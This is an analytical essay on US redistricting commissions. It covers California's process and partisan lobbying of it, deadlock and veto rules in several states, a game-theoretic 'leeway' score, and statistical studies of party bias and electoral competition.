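The first commission included a farmer who also owned a bookshop, an insurance lawyer, an architect and a former director of the US Census Bureau. Between February and June 2011 it held 34 hearings around the state and heard 2,700 speakers. Its budget for drawing the maps was just over $1 million, and members received $300 a day plus expenses. When money ran short, it stopped paying for transcripts of its hearings. Jodie Filkins-Webber, the insurance lawyer, kept practicing law and told ProPublica that she worked about 18 hours a day.

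The shortage of time and money also reduced public involvement. After widespread criticism of its first draft maps in June, the commission stopped publishing formal drafts and holding hearings around the state, and worked from Sacramento instead. Anyone could watch online, but groups that wanted to argue their case in person had to pay to travel there. The public then had two weeks to comment on the near-final maps.

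Opponents sued over the congressional and state Senate maps, arguing that race had been the main consideration in some districts. Another suit claimed that the selection process improperly favored applicants because of their race, ethnicity or sex. None of the suits changed a map. The US Justice Department, which then had to approve voting changes in four California counties, cleared the maps in January 2012.

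The second commission started badly. It parted with its first executive director, and its chosen voting-rights lawyer left for a job at the White House. In May 2021 critics accused it of breaking the state's open-meetings law (Los Angeles Times, *Redistricting commission accused of violating open-meetings law and other failures*, 2021). Then the census figures arrived about six months later in the year than they had in 2011. CalMatters (2021), a nonprofit newsroom, attributed the delay to the pandemic and to interference by the Trump administration. The commission asked to extend its deadline into January, but the state Supreme Court held it to 27 December.

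Because of the pandemic, the commission met online, and viewers could watch its staff move district lines as commissioners gave instructions. Grose estimates that its meetings lasted more than 1,500 hours in total. In the same cycle, Wisconsin's legislature held one public hearing, which lasted about eight hours. But the California commission did not always use its time well. The commissioners usually began each day's mapping in the north and worked south, so they often reached Los Angeles County, probably the hardest area in the state to map, when everyone was tired. They left many of the county's problems unresolved in the November draft.

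They nevertheless approved every map unanimously on 20 December. CalMatters' *No legal battles for California's new election maps* (2022) reports that the period for challenges ended on 10 February with no lawsuit. This suggests that neither party thought a court would give it much better maps, but it doesn't prove that the maps were fair, since people also decline to sue when they expect to lose. California's second round is a counterexample to Cain's 2012 finding that citizen commissions did not make lawsuits less likely.

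### Testimony from interested parties

The fourth criterion makes the commission depend on information from outsiders. The Census Bureau supplies population figures and maps show city limits, but there is no official list of communities of interest. Commissioners mostly have to ask people where these communities are, and politicians and their friends are among those with the strongest reasons to answer.

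ProPublica obtained internal emails and memos showing how Democratic members of Congress prepared for this in 2011. They met by region to discuss districts that would suit them all. The party then recruited local voters, officials, unions and community groups to testify for those districts without mentioning its involvement.

The most elaborate case concerned Jerry McNerney, a Democratic congressman who had won by about one point in 2010. Paul Mitchell, a consultant McNerney had hired, drew the maps for a Facebook page called OneSanJoaquin, which urged residents to ask for a united San Joaquin County and gave them maps and testimony to use. This seemed to help the Republicans, who wanted a district that kept the county whole and extended south into conservative territory. But the Voting Rights Act protected a Latino district to the south, so a united county could get the extra people it needed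 only by extending west into Democratic suburbs of the San Francisco Bay Area. More than a dozen people delivered or sent in the ready-made testimony. By the Democrats' own analysis, McNerney would have won the new district by seven points.

In another case, a woman told the commission that she spoke for Asian Americans in the San Gabriel Valley, but she was a lobbyist living in Sacramento, 400 miles away. The institute she represented had no full-time staff, and a political consultant to the local congresswoman, Judy Chu, had registered its website. The commission moved Rosemead, a town where Chu was popular, into her district. To make room, it moved South El Monte, a mostly Latino town, into a more affluent district across the mountains. South El Monte's mayor said the new lines made no sense.

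The commissioners had made such tactics harder to spot by refusing to look at any data on how a map would affect the parties. The law only barred them from drawing districts for partisan reasons, and one of their mapping consultants warned against going without the data. Stanley Forbes, the farmer with the bookshop, called the lack of data "liberating". It removed the temptation to favor a party, but it also meant that when a dozen witnesses asked for the same line, nobody on the commission could check which party would gain.

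Forbes replied to ProPublica that some witnesses in any large hearing would be "political shills" and that commissioners had done their best to identify them. Zoe Lofgren, who led California's Democrats in the House, said that members were entitled to comment like any other citizen and had no control over the result. In a 2016 report, quoted in Christopher and Kamal's *Between the Lines*, the commission acknowledged the lobbying but insisted that it had "maintained its absolute independence". It had considered eligibility rules for witnesses and found them "largely unnecessary", though it warned its successors that people could "stack" testimony.

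ProPublica showed that the Democrats tried to mislead the commission, but had more trouble showing how much they affected the maps. Commissioners already had a legal reason to keep San Joaquin County whole, so they might have drawn a similar district without the Facebook page. The evidence of influence is stronger for Rosemead, because Chu seemed likely to get an unfavourable district until the late testimony arrived.

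ProPublica also cites an internal forecast that Democrats would gain six or seven seats statewide, when most people had expected no more than one or two. The forecast is suggestive, but the old map had protected incumbents of both parties, and any mapmaker who ignored incumbents would have put some of their seats at risk. Not every Democrat benefited, either. Common Cause pointed out in its rebuttal that the commission had put two Democratic congressmen, Howard Berman and Brad Sherman, in the same district. A Los Angeles Times editorial (2011) found the tactics cynical but saw "scant evidence" that they had made the process illegitimate.

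People with a stake in the maps can still influence what the commission hears, even though they can't serve on it. A witness with a hidden motive may be telling the truth, and Rosemead may well have had good reasons to stay with its neighbours. But South El Monte had reasons too, and no consultant was presenting them, so even true testimony can give the commission a distorted picture. Testimony from people without hidden motives is also uneven. In 2021, callers sometimes waited for hours to speak, which is much easier for people with flexible jobs and good English.

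The volume of comments makes the problem worse. The second commission received 32,410 written comments, and reading each for two minutes would take one person 27 forty-hour weeks. Its members divided the work by region and relied on staff to sort the comments. The first commission kept its testimony in disorganized handwritten notes and computer files, and estimates of how many submissions it received range from 22,000 to more than 40,000. Commissioners with too much to read will tend to favour whoever brings a finished map. "Other people offered testimony; we offered solutions," said the head of a business group whose plan for the San Fernando Valley the commission adopted.

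Rival interests can expose each other's claims only if both sides take part. In 2011 national Republicans stayed largely out of the process, and ProPublica found that individual Republicans had little success. Ten years later, Christopher and Kamal found undisclosed partisans on both sides. A Republican candidate for Congress introduced himself as a small business owner and a Marine veteran when he asked for a district that would have suited his campaign. The chair of the Orange County Democrats, who described herself as a labour organiser, wanted to divide the county's coast between districts, while the head of a local Republican club asked to keep it together, so the commissioners heard both arguments even if they didn't know who was making them.

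California doesn't require witnesses to declare a party role or a candidacy. Jessica Levinson, a law professor and former member of Los Angeles's ethics commission, told the two reporters that knowing who is speaking helps listeners evaluate the message. Disclosure would be easy and would have identified the candidate and the party chair. It would be less effective with ordinary residents who read from a consultant's script, because they may have no formal tie to declare. Sadhwani, who chaired the commission at the time, worried more about discouraging people from speaking, and said that she and her colleagues gave coordinated comments no extra weight.

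Commissioners can also check whether witnesses apply their arguments consistently. Late in the 2021 round, San Jose's mayor, Sam Liccardo, protested that the congressional map split his city four ways. He was about to leave office, and Sadhwani suspected that he wanted a city-based seat to run for. The commission worked out how his request would affect the rest of the state. Sadhwani then pointed out that the Assembly map also split San Jose several times, and that the mayor hadn't complained about that one. The commission kept the congressional lines.

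## How vetoes and deadlocks return control to the parties

California's politicians cannot reject a map that the state's commission has approved. Many other commissions have less power, and some can only advise. *Redistricting Commissions in the 2021 Redistricting Cycle* (Hammitt, Leeper and Mulji, 2024) counts 22 states that used a commission of some kind in 2021. In four states, the commission's congressional map was only a draft for the legislature, and CNN's *A fair maps success story or multi-layered stages of Dante's hell* reports that only Maine's legislature adopted its commission's draft.

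States' redistricting procedures vary more than labels such as "independent" or "advisory" suggest. *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (McCartan, Kenny and colleagues, 2026) records how each state with more than one congressional district drew its map after the 2010 and 2020 censuses. The 87 procedures fell into 58 combinations of rules and party control, 41 of which occurred only once.

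Parties can regain control at a veto point, where somebody can block or replace a commission's decision. They can also regain it when the commission deadlocks, because the rules then pass the map to somebody else. A party that expects to do better under that fallback has little reason to compromise. The table gives the rules for congressional maps in five states and what happened in 2021–22.

| State | Who proposes | Who can block | Who decides after a deadlock | Result |
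|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13 citizens chosen by lot | No politician; the state supreme court can send a map back | The same citizens, by ranking plans, then by lot | Commission's map |
| New York | 10 members, 8 of them chosen by party leaders | Legislature and governor | Legislature | Legislature's map, then a special master's |
| Ohio | Legislature, with support from both parties | Minority party, but only for a ten-year map; governor | A commission of politicians, then the legislature's majority | Party-line map |
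| Virginia | 8 legislators and 8 citizens | Any three legislators or any three citizens on the commission; legislature | State supreme court | Court's map |
| Iowa | Nonpartisan staff | Legislature and governor | Legislature | Staff's second map |

### Deadlocks that favour the majority

New York's voters approved their commission in 2014, after a long series of legislative stalemates that had often ended in federal court. The four party leaders in the legislature appoint eight members, who then choose two more. Current and recent legislators, lobbyists and party chairs can't serve. A plan needs seven of the ten votes, including some from each party's appointees. But Hammitt and colleagues explain that one of the two extra members sided with each party, so the commission was in practice split five to five.

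If no plan gets seven votes, the commission sends the legislature the plan with the most votes, or all the tied plans if there is a tie. Legislators must then vote yes or no without amendments. If they reject the first set of maps, the commission has to prepare a second. They may make changes only after rejecting the second set, and a 2012 statute barred changes affecting more than 2 per cent of the people in any district.

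*In the Matter of Tim Harkenrider v. Kathy Hochul* (DiFiore, 2022) describes how this broke down. The commission sent two plans, one from each party's side, and the legislature rejected both. On 24 January 2022, a day before its second plan was due, the commission announced that it was deadlocked and would send nothing more. Within a week the Democrats, who had supermajorities in both chambers, passed their own maps. The governor signed them on 3 February, in legislation that also set aside the 2 per cent limit. One chamber later told the court that it had no reason to consult Republicans and called such talks "time-wasting political theater".

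The commission's Republicans blamed the deadlock on its Democrats, who they said would negotiate only from Democratic maps. Even if that is unfair, the Democratic members had little to lose from a deadlock, because their party would decide what came next.

A group of voters sued on the day the governor signed the maps. Their expert, Sean Trende, compared the congressional map with sets of 5,000 and 10,000 maps drawn by computer. He testified that it was an extreme outlier, likely to cut the number of Republican seats from eight to four. The state's experts disputed his method and said that the map had more Republican districts than the simulated ones. On 27 April the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, voided the congressional and state Senate maps. Chief Judge DiFiore wrote that legislators had done "exactly what they would have done" without the reform. The court ordered a neutral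 expert to help redraw the maps, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Harkenrider v. Hochul* reports that the court expected them to be ready for primaries in August.

The choice of remedy mattered as much as the ruling. Judge Shirley Troutman agreed that the legislature had violated the procedure, but she would have ordered it to adopt one of the commission's two plans, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch Harkenrider v. Hochul*. Democratic legislators would presumably have picked the Democratic plan. The decision went to the special master instead of either party only because a majority of the judges preferred that remedy.

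Ohio tries to encourage compromise by limiting how long a one-party map can last. McCartan, Ebowe and colleagues (2024) describe the steps for congressional maps in an earlier version of the 2026 study with the same title. The legislature goes first and needs support from both parties. If it fails, a commission takes over, and at least two of its members from each party must agree. If that fails too, the majority can pass a map alone, but that map lasts for only two elections. For the state legislature's own districts, the commission draws the first map, and a map passed on a party-line vote lasts four years instead of ten.

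The members of Ohio's commission are politicians, and in 2021 most of them were Republicans. The designers assumed that a majority would compromise if it might be out of power in four years. But a party that feels safe doesn't have that worry, and Hammitt and colleagues point out that the gerrymander itself can help keep it safe. The Republicans repeatedly passed state legislative maps on party lines.

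Ohio's written standard was stricter than California's, requiring the share of districts leaning towards each party to "correspond closely" to voters' statewide preferences. Opponents repeatedly won in court on such grounds, but the standard achieved little because each victory sent the map back to the people who had drawn it. According to McCartan and colleagues, those mapmakers changed as little as they could, so every new version of the state legislative plan moved only a little closer to neutral.

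In 2024, campaigners proposed a constitutional amendment to replace the politicians with a citizens' commission. It would also have required each party's share of districts to be within three percentage points of its statewide support or, failing that, as close as possible. Voters rejected it that November.

### Deadlocks that favour nobody in advance

Virginia gave neither party control of the fallback. Its commission had eight legislators and eight citizens, with equal numbers from each party. A congressional map needed six votes from the legislators and six from the citizens. LSE USAPP's *As states redistrict the gerrymandering wars* (2021) notes that the reform came through the legislature, which may explain why legislators kept half the seats.

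The members of Virginia's redistricting commission began by agreeing unanimously to ignore political data and incumbents' addresses. They couldn't agree on lawyers or mapmakers, so they hired Democratic and Republican ones. They never agreed on what to tell the mapmakers about race. In October 2021 they split eight to eight over which state legislative maps to work from, and three Democratic citizens walked out. On the congressional map, they argued about how many seats each party should get. One proposal had five Democratic seats, four Republican and two competitive, and another had five Democratic, five Republican and one competitive. Both failed by eight votes to eight, the commission missed its deadline, and the Virginia Supreme Court took over.

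Brian Cannon, who had campaigned for the amendment, told Washington Monthly that sending the map to the court was "a feature, not a bug". He believed Republican legislators let the talks fail because they wrongly expected the justices to give them a gerrymander. Cannon was defending his own reform, and nobody can be sure what those legislators expected. But if he is right, a neutral fallback doesn't prevent deadlock when one party expects the fallback to favor it, though it does limit what that party can gain.

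A tie-breaker prevents deadlock but does not always choose a map for a good reason. In 2021, New Jersey's tie-breaker said both parties had applied his standards well. He chose the Democratic congressional map because Republicans had drawn the previous one.

Michigan went furthest in removing the parties' opportunities to intervene. In 2018, its voters replaced a redistricting process run by the legislature and governor with a citizens' commission. *Independent citizens redistricting commission for state legislative and congressional districts*, which the Michigan Legislature publishes, requires invitations to at least 10,000 randomly chosen voters, although anyone eligible can apply. The secretary of state draws 200 names from the applicants, weighted to resemble the state's population. Legislative leaders can strike at most 20 of them, a much smaller share than in California. A second draw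 then picks all 13 commissioners: four Democrats, four Republicans and five people who belong to neither party.

Adopting a map takes seven votes, with at least two from each of the three groups. Three Democrats or three Republicans can therefore block a map, as they can in California, but they can't send the decision to a more favourable body. After a deadlock, each commissioner may submit a plan, and all 13 rank the plans. With 13 plans, a first-place ranking is worth 13 points and a last-place ranking one. A map that one party's four members rank first and everyone else ranks last would get 61 points, while a map that everyone ranks fourth would get 130. At least two commissioners from outside the author's group must also rank the winning plan in the top half. If no plan qualifies, the secretary of state picks one at random.

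The commission never needed this procedure. It adopted the congressional map by eight votes to five in December 2021, with two Democrats, two Republicans and four independents in favour, and three of the other five members said it was their second choice. The state Senate map passed nine to four and the state House map eleven to two. Hammitt and colleagues think the ranking rule encouraged members to support maps with broad appeal. That is plausible, but one round of redistricting isn't enough to separate the effect of the rule from that of having five independents.

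The legislature can't withhold the commission's funding either. It must provide a sum equal to at least a quarter of the secretary of state's general budget, and the commission can sue if that isn't enough. If a map breaks the law, the Michigan Supreme Court must return it to the commission, and no other body may adopt a map.

That last rule resembles Ohio's, but it returns the map to commissioners who have no seats at stake. The rule was tested, in a sense, in December 2023, when a federal court found that the commission had racially gerrymandered districts around Detroit. The commission had no politicians on it, but it had followed bad advice from its lawyers, who urged it to aim for low percentages of Black voters despite some commissioners' misgivings. It redrew the state House districts before the 2024 election.

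Before the 2018 vote, the Citizens Research Council of Michigan (2018) listed as a drawback that commissioners would be unelected and accountable only to each other. Removing a commissioner takes ten of the commission's 13 votes. Voters who dislike the map can complain or sue, but they can't vote the commissioners out.

### Iowa's second map

Iowa's legislature has far more formal power than Michigan's because it can reject the staff's maps and controls the final fallback. State courts offer no clear way to challenge a partisan gerrymander. The legislature's deference, which Cain saw in 2012, was therefore voluntary.

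McCartan and colleagues report that in the latest round, the Republican legislature rejected the staff's first map and adopted their second, which favoured Republicans more. The staff may only have fixed the faults that legislators named. But drafters have a reason to accommodate a party that they know can reject and eventually replace their work, so a veto can influence a map even when its holders draw none of it.

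*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Wang and Sippy, 2025) examined all fifty states and found that legislatures frequently undermined commissions that were only advisory, were dominated by one party, or lacked clear court oversight. These are useful warning signs, but many states have several of them in different combinations, and a list can't show how the steps in the process affect each other. For instance, a governor's veto is a strong check on a legislature run by the other party but no check on one run by the governor's allies.

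### Scoring a whole procedure

McCartan and colleagues reduce each procedure to one number, called leeway, which measures how far a party can tilt the final map after every step of the procedure is taken into account. They code 14 features of each state's process, including who draws the first map, who can veto it, who takes over after a deadlock and which party controls each of these. They also record whether state courts will hear claims of partisan gerrymandering.

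They then treat redistricting as a game between the two parties. A map's bias runs from −4, the largest Democratic advantage, to +4, the largest Republican one. The game is zero-sum, so a map with a bias of 2 is worth 2 to Republicans and −2 to Democrats. The model assigns courts and nonpartisan commissions typical behaviour, partly governed by chance, rather than treating them as players trying to win. A nonpartisan commission, for example, starts with a neutral map but shifts towards the party that vetoes it, much as Iowa's staff appeared to do.

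The researchers work backward from the last party to act, determining what it would do, then what the party before it would do knowing that, and so on to the first map. The state's score is the expected bias of the final map.

A simplified example, which does not come from the paper, shows the method. Suppose one party controls the legislature and can draw any map with a bias *x* between 0 and 4 in its own favour. With no check, it picks 4. Suppose instead that a court replaces the map with a neutral one with probability *x*/4, so that more extreme maps are more likely to be replaced. The map survives with probability 1 − *x*/4, and the party's expected bias is *x*(1 − *x*/4).

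| Bias the party picks | Chance that the court replaces the map | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

The party does best by picking a map with a bias of 2, which gives it an expected bias of 1. The court has reduced the expected bias from 4 to 1, partly by striking down maps and partly by making the party more cautious.

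Adding a commission that always proposes a neutral map doesn't change the expected bias if the same legislature can reject that map and draw its own. The party knows that its own map is worth 1 and the commission's is worth 0, so it rejects the commission's, and the expected bias stays at 1. Removing the legislature's power to reject lowers the expected bias to 0. If the legislature keeps that power and there is no court, the party draws a map with a bias of 4.

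New York's Democrats were in roughly the same position as this legislature. They could bypass the commission, but a court might object. They seem to have drawn a more extreme map than the court would tolerate. This was the first round of redistricting under the 2014 rules, so they had no earlier ruling to help them judge the risk.

In the 2024 version of the paper, McCartan and colleagues work through a calculation with more steps for Alabama, where Republicans held both the legislature and the governorship. The governor's veto was therefore no restraint, and the only realistic threat to a map was a lawsuit under the Voting Rights Act. With typical settings, the legislature draws a map with a bias of 4 and expects a bias of 2.84 after allowing for the courts. Unlike the party in the illustration, it does best by drawing the most extreme map. The Supreme Court's *Callais* ruling in 2026 made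 such lawsuits harder to win, so the courts are probably a weaker check than the model assumes.

McCartan and colleagues calculate two main versions of the score. For realised leeway, they use the parties that actually held each office. For maximum leeway, they assume that one party holds every partisan office, which makes it a better test of the rules themselves. Michigan's maximum leeway fell from near 4 in the 2010 round, the highest value in the study, to about 0 in the 2020 round. Ohio's fell by only a little over 1.

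New York's maximum leeway also dropped sharply, most likely because of the courts, although its legislature could still replace the commission's maps. The researchers classify New York as closed to partisan gerrymandering claims in the 2010 round and open to them in the 2020 round. In the illustration, too, the court reduced the bias, rather than the commission that the party could bypass.

### What the score leaves out

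Most of the model's 19 adjustable numbers are assumptions about lawsuits: how likely somebody is to sue, how likely judges are to agree, and what map follows. The researchers chose plausible ranges from their experience of past cases and averaged the results of 200 random settings. The ranking of states hardly changed from one setting to another, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the particular numbers. But every setting shares the same basic assumptions about how courts and parties behave, so the comparison doesn't test those assumptions.

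The model also predicted that courts would draw about 33 of the 87 final maps, but they drew only 17. Legislatures drew about 20 of those 33. McCartan and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since at most it slightly understates leeway in states where courts can review maps. That seems fair for comparing states with each other, but some legislatures still look more constrained in the model than they were.

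In a zero-sum game, no deal can benefit both parties. The researchers acknowledge that this excludes agreements to protect incumbents, such as California's 2001 map. In Washington State in 2021, two Democratic and two Republican appointees negotiated a different kind of bargain in secret, violating the state's open-meetings law. Hammitt and colleagues say that each side pursued its own party's priorities. A federal court later found that the resulting state legislative map violated the Voting Rights Act by denying Latino voters in the Yakima Valley a district they were entitled to. A single scale from Democratic to Republican advantage doesn't measure harm to voters when the parties share the gains.

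The score also covers only formal powers, not customs. Iowa's realised leeway is near the Republican end of the scale in both rounds, alongside Kansas, where the legislature draws the map itself. That is correct on paper, because Iowa's Republicans could have rejected every staff map and written their own, but they rejected only one.

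## What commissions have changed in congressional elections

Comparing the maps of states with and without commissions is an unreliable way to measure the commissions' effect, because the two groups of states differ in other ways. McCartan and colleagues point out that many of the states with commissions are medium-sized or large and lean Democratic. Reform also tends to come from citizens' campaigns, which are more likely to succeed in states that allow ballot initiatives. If states with commissions would have had fairer maps anyway, a simple comparison overstates what the commissions achieved.

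Where voters live also affects the results, whoever draws the lines. Democrats cluster in cities, so compact districts tend to give them huge majorities in a few seats and leave too few Democrats to win the neighbouring ones. A neutral mapmaker can therefore produce a map that favours Republicans.

### Simulated maps as a baseline

To account for geography, researchers compare a state's real map with thousands of maps drawn by a computer program. The program follows the state's own rules on matters such as population, compactness and county lines, but uses no information about parties. Researchers then estimate how many seats each party would win under each map, using past presidential results and allowing for random swings so that one unusual election doesn't determine the result. The gap between the real map and the simulated average shows how much the real map helps one party beyond what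 geography and the rules would produce. Sean Trende's testimony against New York's map in 2022 relied on the same idea.

*Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the 44 states that redrew congressional districts after the 2020 census. In 20 of them, the real map differed from the simulated ones by more than chance would explain. Republicans gained 8.6 seats over the baseline in some states and Democrats gained 6.2 in others, for a net Republican gain of only about two seats.

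Because of this cancelling, the national total is a poor test of reform. Democrats drew Illinois's map and gained almost two seats from it. If Illinois alone had adopted a commission, its map would probably have been fairer, but the House as a whole would have tilted further towards Republicans.

Some maps from nonpartisan bodies differed from the baseline, with Michigan's favouring Democrats and Iowa's favouring Republicans. But Michigan's rules require partisan fairness, and Kenny and colleagues left that requirement out of their simulations because it wasn't clear which measure of fairness to use. A map drawn to offset the Democrats' geographic disadvantage will therefore look biased compared with the simulated ones. The method can also miss bias, because if a state's rules favour a party, the simulated maps will too.

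*Gerrymandering, geographic polarization, and electoral competition* (2025) compares real House maps with simulated neutral ones. Between the 2010 and 2020 rounds of redistricting, the number of highly competitive seats fell from about 67 to 50 in the simulated maps and from 47 to 34 in the real ones. The simulated maps lost about 17 of these seats because rural districts became more Republican and many urban ones more Democratic. Neutral mapmakers in every state would therefore have added about 16 highly competitive seats in the 2020 round, but they couldn't have reversed the loss caused by this geographic change.

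### Party bias

McCartan and colleagues use these baselines to estimate the effect of changing a state's procedure. Their 87 cases are 43 states in the 2010 round and 44 in the 2020 round. For each state, they measure how its map changed relative to the simulated maps and relate that to the change in its leeway, their score for how far a party can tilt the final map. States that kept the same procedure show what would probably have happened without reform. This is a difference-in-differences design, illustrated below with invented figures for two states.

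| | State that reformed | State that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Republican seats, 2010 map | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of simulated maps, 2010 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| **Excess Republican seats, 2010** | **1.5** | **0.9** |
| Expected Republican seats, 2020 map | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Average of simulated maps, 2020 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| **Excess Republican seats, 2020** | **0.4** | **0.7** |
| **Change in excess** | **−1.1** | **−0.2** |

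Republicans lost 1.3 expected seats in the state that reformed. Geography explains 0.2 of that, because the simulated average fell from 7.0 to 6.8. The other 1.1 is a fall in excess seats, but the excess also fell by 0.2 in the state that changed nothing, so the estimated effect of the reform is a loss of 0.9 seats. The real analysis uses a regression on all the states together, and adjusts for factors such as a state's number of districts, its earlier presidential vote and whether it allows ballot initiatives.

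McCartan and colleagues estimate that moving from a one-party legislature to an independent commission removes 0.6 excess seats per state, whichever party had them. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true effect is between 0.06 and 1.20 seats. The figure in their summary is about 0.5, but that matches an earlier draft, so 0.6 is probably the current estimate. Half a seat is a lot, since a congressional gerrymander usually gains a party less than one or two seats in a state. But the range is wide, and its lower end is barely above zero.

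The width is unsurprising because only eight states had a change in maximum leeway, the version of the score that ignores which party is in power. Lawsuits caused the change in New Mexico, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The other five states, Colorado, Michigan, New York, Ohio and Virginia, had new procedures with little in common. California and Arizona used commissions in both rounds, so they count as unchanged, and the estimate provides little evidence about what their commissions achieved.

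The design also assumes that, without reform, Michigan's map would have changed much as maps did in similar states such as Wisconsin. Researchers normally check this by comparing how the two groups of states changed before the reform. McCartan and colleagues couldn't, because public precinct results don't go back far enough to simulate maps for the 2000 round. They instead ran a placebo check, applying the same method to each state's presidential vote, which a congressional map shouldn't affect. The estimated effects were close to zero.

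McCartan and colleagues call this strong evidence for their assumptions. The check makes it less likely that the method finds effects where none exist, but it wouldn't detect a change in politicians' willingness to gerrymander if the state's presidential vote still followed the usual trend. A more flexible statistical model gave smaller effects in the same direction.

They also projected what would happen if every state adopted the procedure of New York, Ohio or Michigan while the same parties stayed in power.

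| Procedure adopted everywhere | Extra Democratic seats in the House | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New York's | 3.0 | −0.17 to 6.60 |
| Ohio's | 6.0 | 1.8 to 10.7 |
| Michigan's | 7.8 | 2.1 to 13.9 |

Democrats gain in all three projections because geography and gerrymandering together favoured Republicans in both rounds. McCartan and colleagues warn that commissions wouldn't always help Democrats, and that the projections are exploratory because they extrapolate from a few states to the whole country. In an earlier draft, the projected gain under Michigan's procedure was 22 seats, nearly three times the published figure. Michigan's procedure ranked first in both versions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the number of seats. Some of the maps behind the projection are also no longer in use; The Fulcrum lists ten states with new congressional maps as of May 2026.

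### The efficiency gap

The efficiency gap is a simpler measure of party bias that doesn't require simulations. It is based on wasted votes, which are all votes for losing candidates and any votes for winners beyond the number needed to win. The gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all the votes cast, and the party that wastes fewer votes has the advantage. The table applies this measure to the earlier example of 25 voters, in which a candidate needs three of a district's five votes to win.

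| Map | Seats | A's wasted votes | B's wasted votes | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's voters cracked | A 5, B 0 | 0 | 10 | 40% in A's favour |
| A's voters packed | A 2, B 3 | 9 | 1 | 32% in B's favour |
| Every seat safe | A 3, B 2 | 6 | 4 | 8% in B's favour |

The last map has by far the smallest gap but no contested districts. A map can therefore do well on party bias and badly on competition, which is one reason to judge commissions on each separately.

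In Good Authority, a political science site, Christopher Warshaw, Eric McGhee and Michal Migurski used the efficiency gap to compare the 2022 maps of states with at least three congressional districts. Maps drawn by either party had a gap of about 10 per cent in that party's favour. Maps drawn by commissions, courts and divided governments had an average gap indistinguishable from zero. The pattern held when they compared the new maps with those of 2011 and with simulated maps.

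An average near zero can hide errors in both directions, such as a map that helps Democrats in one state and one that helps Republicans in another. Even so, partisan mapmakers consistently favored their own side, and commissions as a group did not. Niskanen Center's *Will Partisan Redistricting Tip Congress*, an interview with McGhee, adds that both parties have become more extreme when they control redistricting. If so, the benefit of a commission over partisan control is growing, even if commissions draw maps no better than before.

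Courts and divided governments did as well as commissions in this comparison, which supports a point sceptics make. In a research review for a University of Chicago centre, Ansolabehere and Kenny (2024) concluded that commissions had probably helped produce fair maps but that court intervention had mattered far more. They also attributed most of the fall in party bias between the 1990s and the 2010s to the rise of divided government, which forces the parties to bargain.

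They explained why the effect of a commission is hard to isolate. A state that creates one usually adopts stricter and clearer criteria at the same time, so a fairer map could be due to the rules rather than to the people applying them. Courts also review legislators' maps, so the choice is between a legislature and a commission that are both supervised by judges. Kenny is also an author of the 2026 study by McCartan and colleagues, and the two conclusions are compatible because Leeway measures the whole procedure, including the courts, without separating out how much of the improvement comes from the commission.

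Wang and Sippy tried to distinguish between designs using maps from 2021 to 2024. Maps had less party bias and more competition when they came from commissions with the final say, balanced bipartisan procedures, or procedures with binding court review. This agrees with the leeway results. But the same difficulty applies here, because most of the successful commissions came from popular ballot initiatives, and a state whose voters cared enough to pass one might have restrained its mapmakers in other ways.

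### Why studies of competition disagree

Researchers agree less about whether commissions make elections closer. McCartan and colleagues cite eight earlier studies that reached favourable conclusions about commissions and five that found little or no effect on outcomes such as competition and party bias. They estimate that switching from a one-party legislature to an independent commission raises the share of competitive seats in an average state from 25 per cent to 38 per cent, according to their summary, or to 43 per cent, according to their results section, which gives an interval of 28 to 58 per cent. Warshaw, McGhee and Migurski found that commissions drew competitive congressional districts about 10 percentage points more often than partisan legislatures did, but competitive state legislative districts only 2.5 points more often.

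One of the favourable studies, published by Matthew Nelson in 2023, compared House elections from 1982 to 2018 according to who had drawn the districts. It allowed for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year. The odds of a competitive election, in which the Democrat won between 45 and 55 per cent of the two-party vote, were 2.25 times as high in districts drawn by an independent commission as in those drawn by a legislature.

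Odds ratios are easy to misread. If 10 of every 100 districts drawn by legislatures are competitive, the odds are 10 to 90. Multiplying those odds by 2.25 gives 22.5 to 90, or 20 competitive districts in every 100. The share of competitive districts would double, but most districts would still be uncompetitive.

Researchers disagree partly because they define commissions differently. Earlier work that Nelson built on had grouped independent commissions with political ones, whose members are politicians or their appointees. Nelson separated them and found that political commissions didn't differ from legislatures by more than chance would explain. Averaging the two types would therefore make independent commissions look less effective than they are.

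The studies also define "competitive" differently. Kenny and colleagues counted districts where the parties' underlying support was within 2.5 points of an even split. McCartan and colleagues used a sliding scale, on which an evenly divided district counts as one competitive seat and a district divided 60 to 40 counts as 0.14 of one. This is why their starting figure is 25 per cent, while Kenny and colleagues found 34 highly competitive seats out of 435. Nelson used actual results, which also depend on who runs and how much they spend. A new map could raise the sliding-scale figure by bringing many districts a little closer to even, without producing any more close races.

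There are also few cases to study. Independent commissions drew only 17 per cent of House districts after the 2010 census, or roughly 73 seats, and 53 of those were in California. Evidence on commissions from this period therefore comes largely from that state. Nelson reports that 5.2 per cent of California's districts had competitive elections in the decade before the commission and 14.6 per cent afterwards. But the earlier map came from a bipartisan deal in 2001 that protected almost every incumbent, so replacing it was likely to increase competition more than replacing an ordinary legislative map would.

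Another weakness of Nelson's model is that it adjusts for how far each district's presidential vote differed from the nation's, even though mapmakers choose the mix of voters in each district. The adjustment may remove much of the effect that the study was meant to measure, so it is hard to know what the remaining difference represents.

The evidence still suggests that independent commissions modestly increase competition. The results showing an increase come from different methods and partly from different states, and the null results can plausibly be explained by pooled categories and small samples. The size of the increase is much less certain, and it depends on a commission's instructions. Colorado's rules require mapmakers to seek competitive districts, whereas California's criteria don't mention competitiveness.

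### Incumbents and polarisation

Commissions seem to have done little to threaten incumbents. Nelson's study found that they reduced the odds of the incumbent party holding a seat by 52 per cent. Incumbent parties have won 94 per cent of House races since the 2010 round, and cutting those odds by 52 per cent would lower the rate only to about 88 per cent. Ansolabehere and Kenny also cite research which found that commissions often protect incumbents. Commissions can do this unintentionally, since keeping towns together and following old boundaries can preserve much of a member's existing district.

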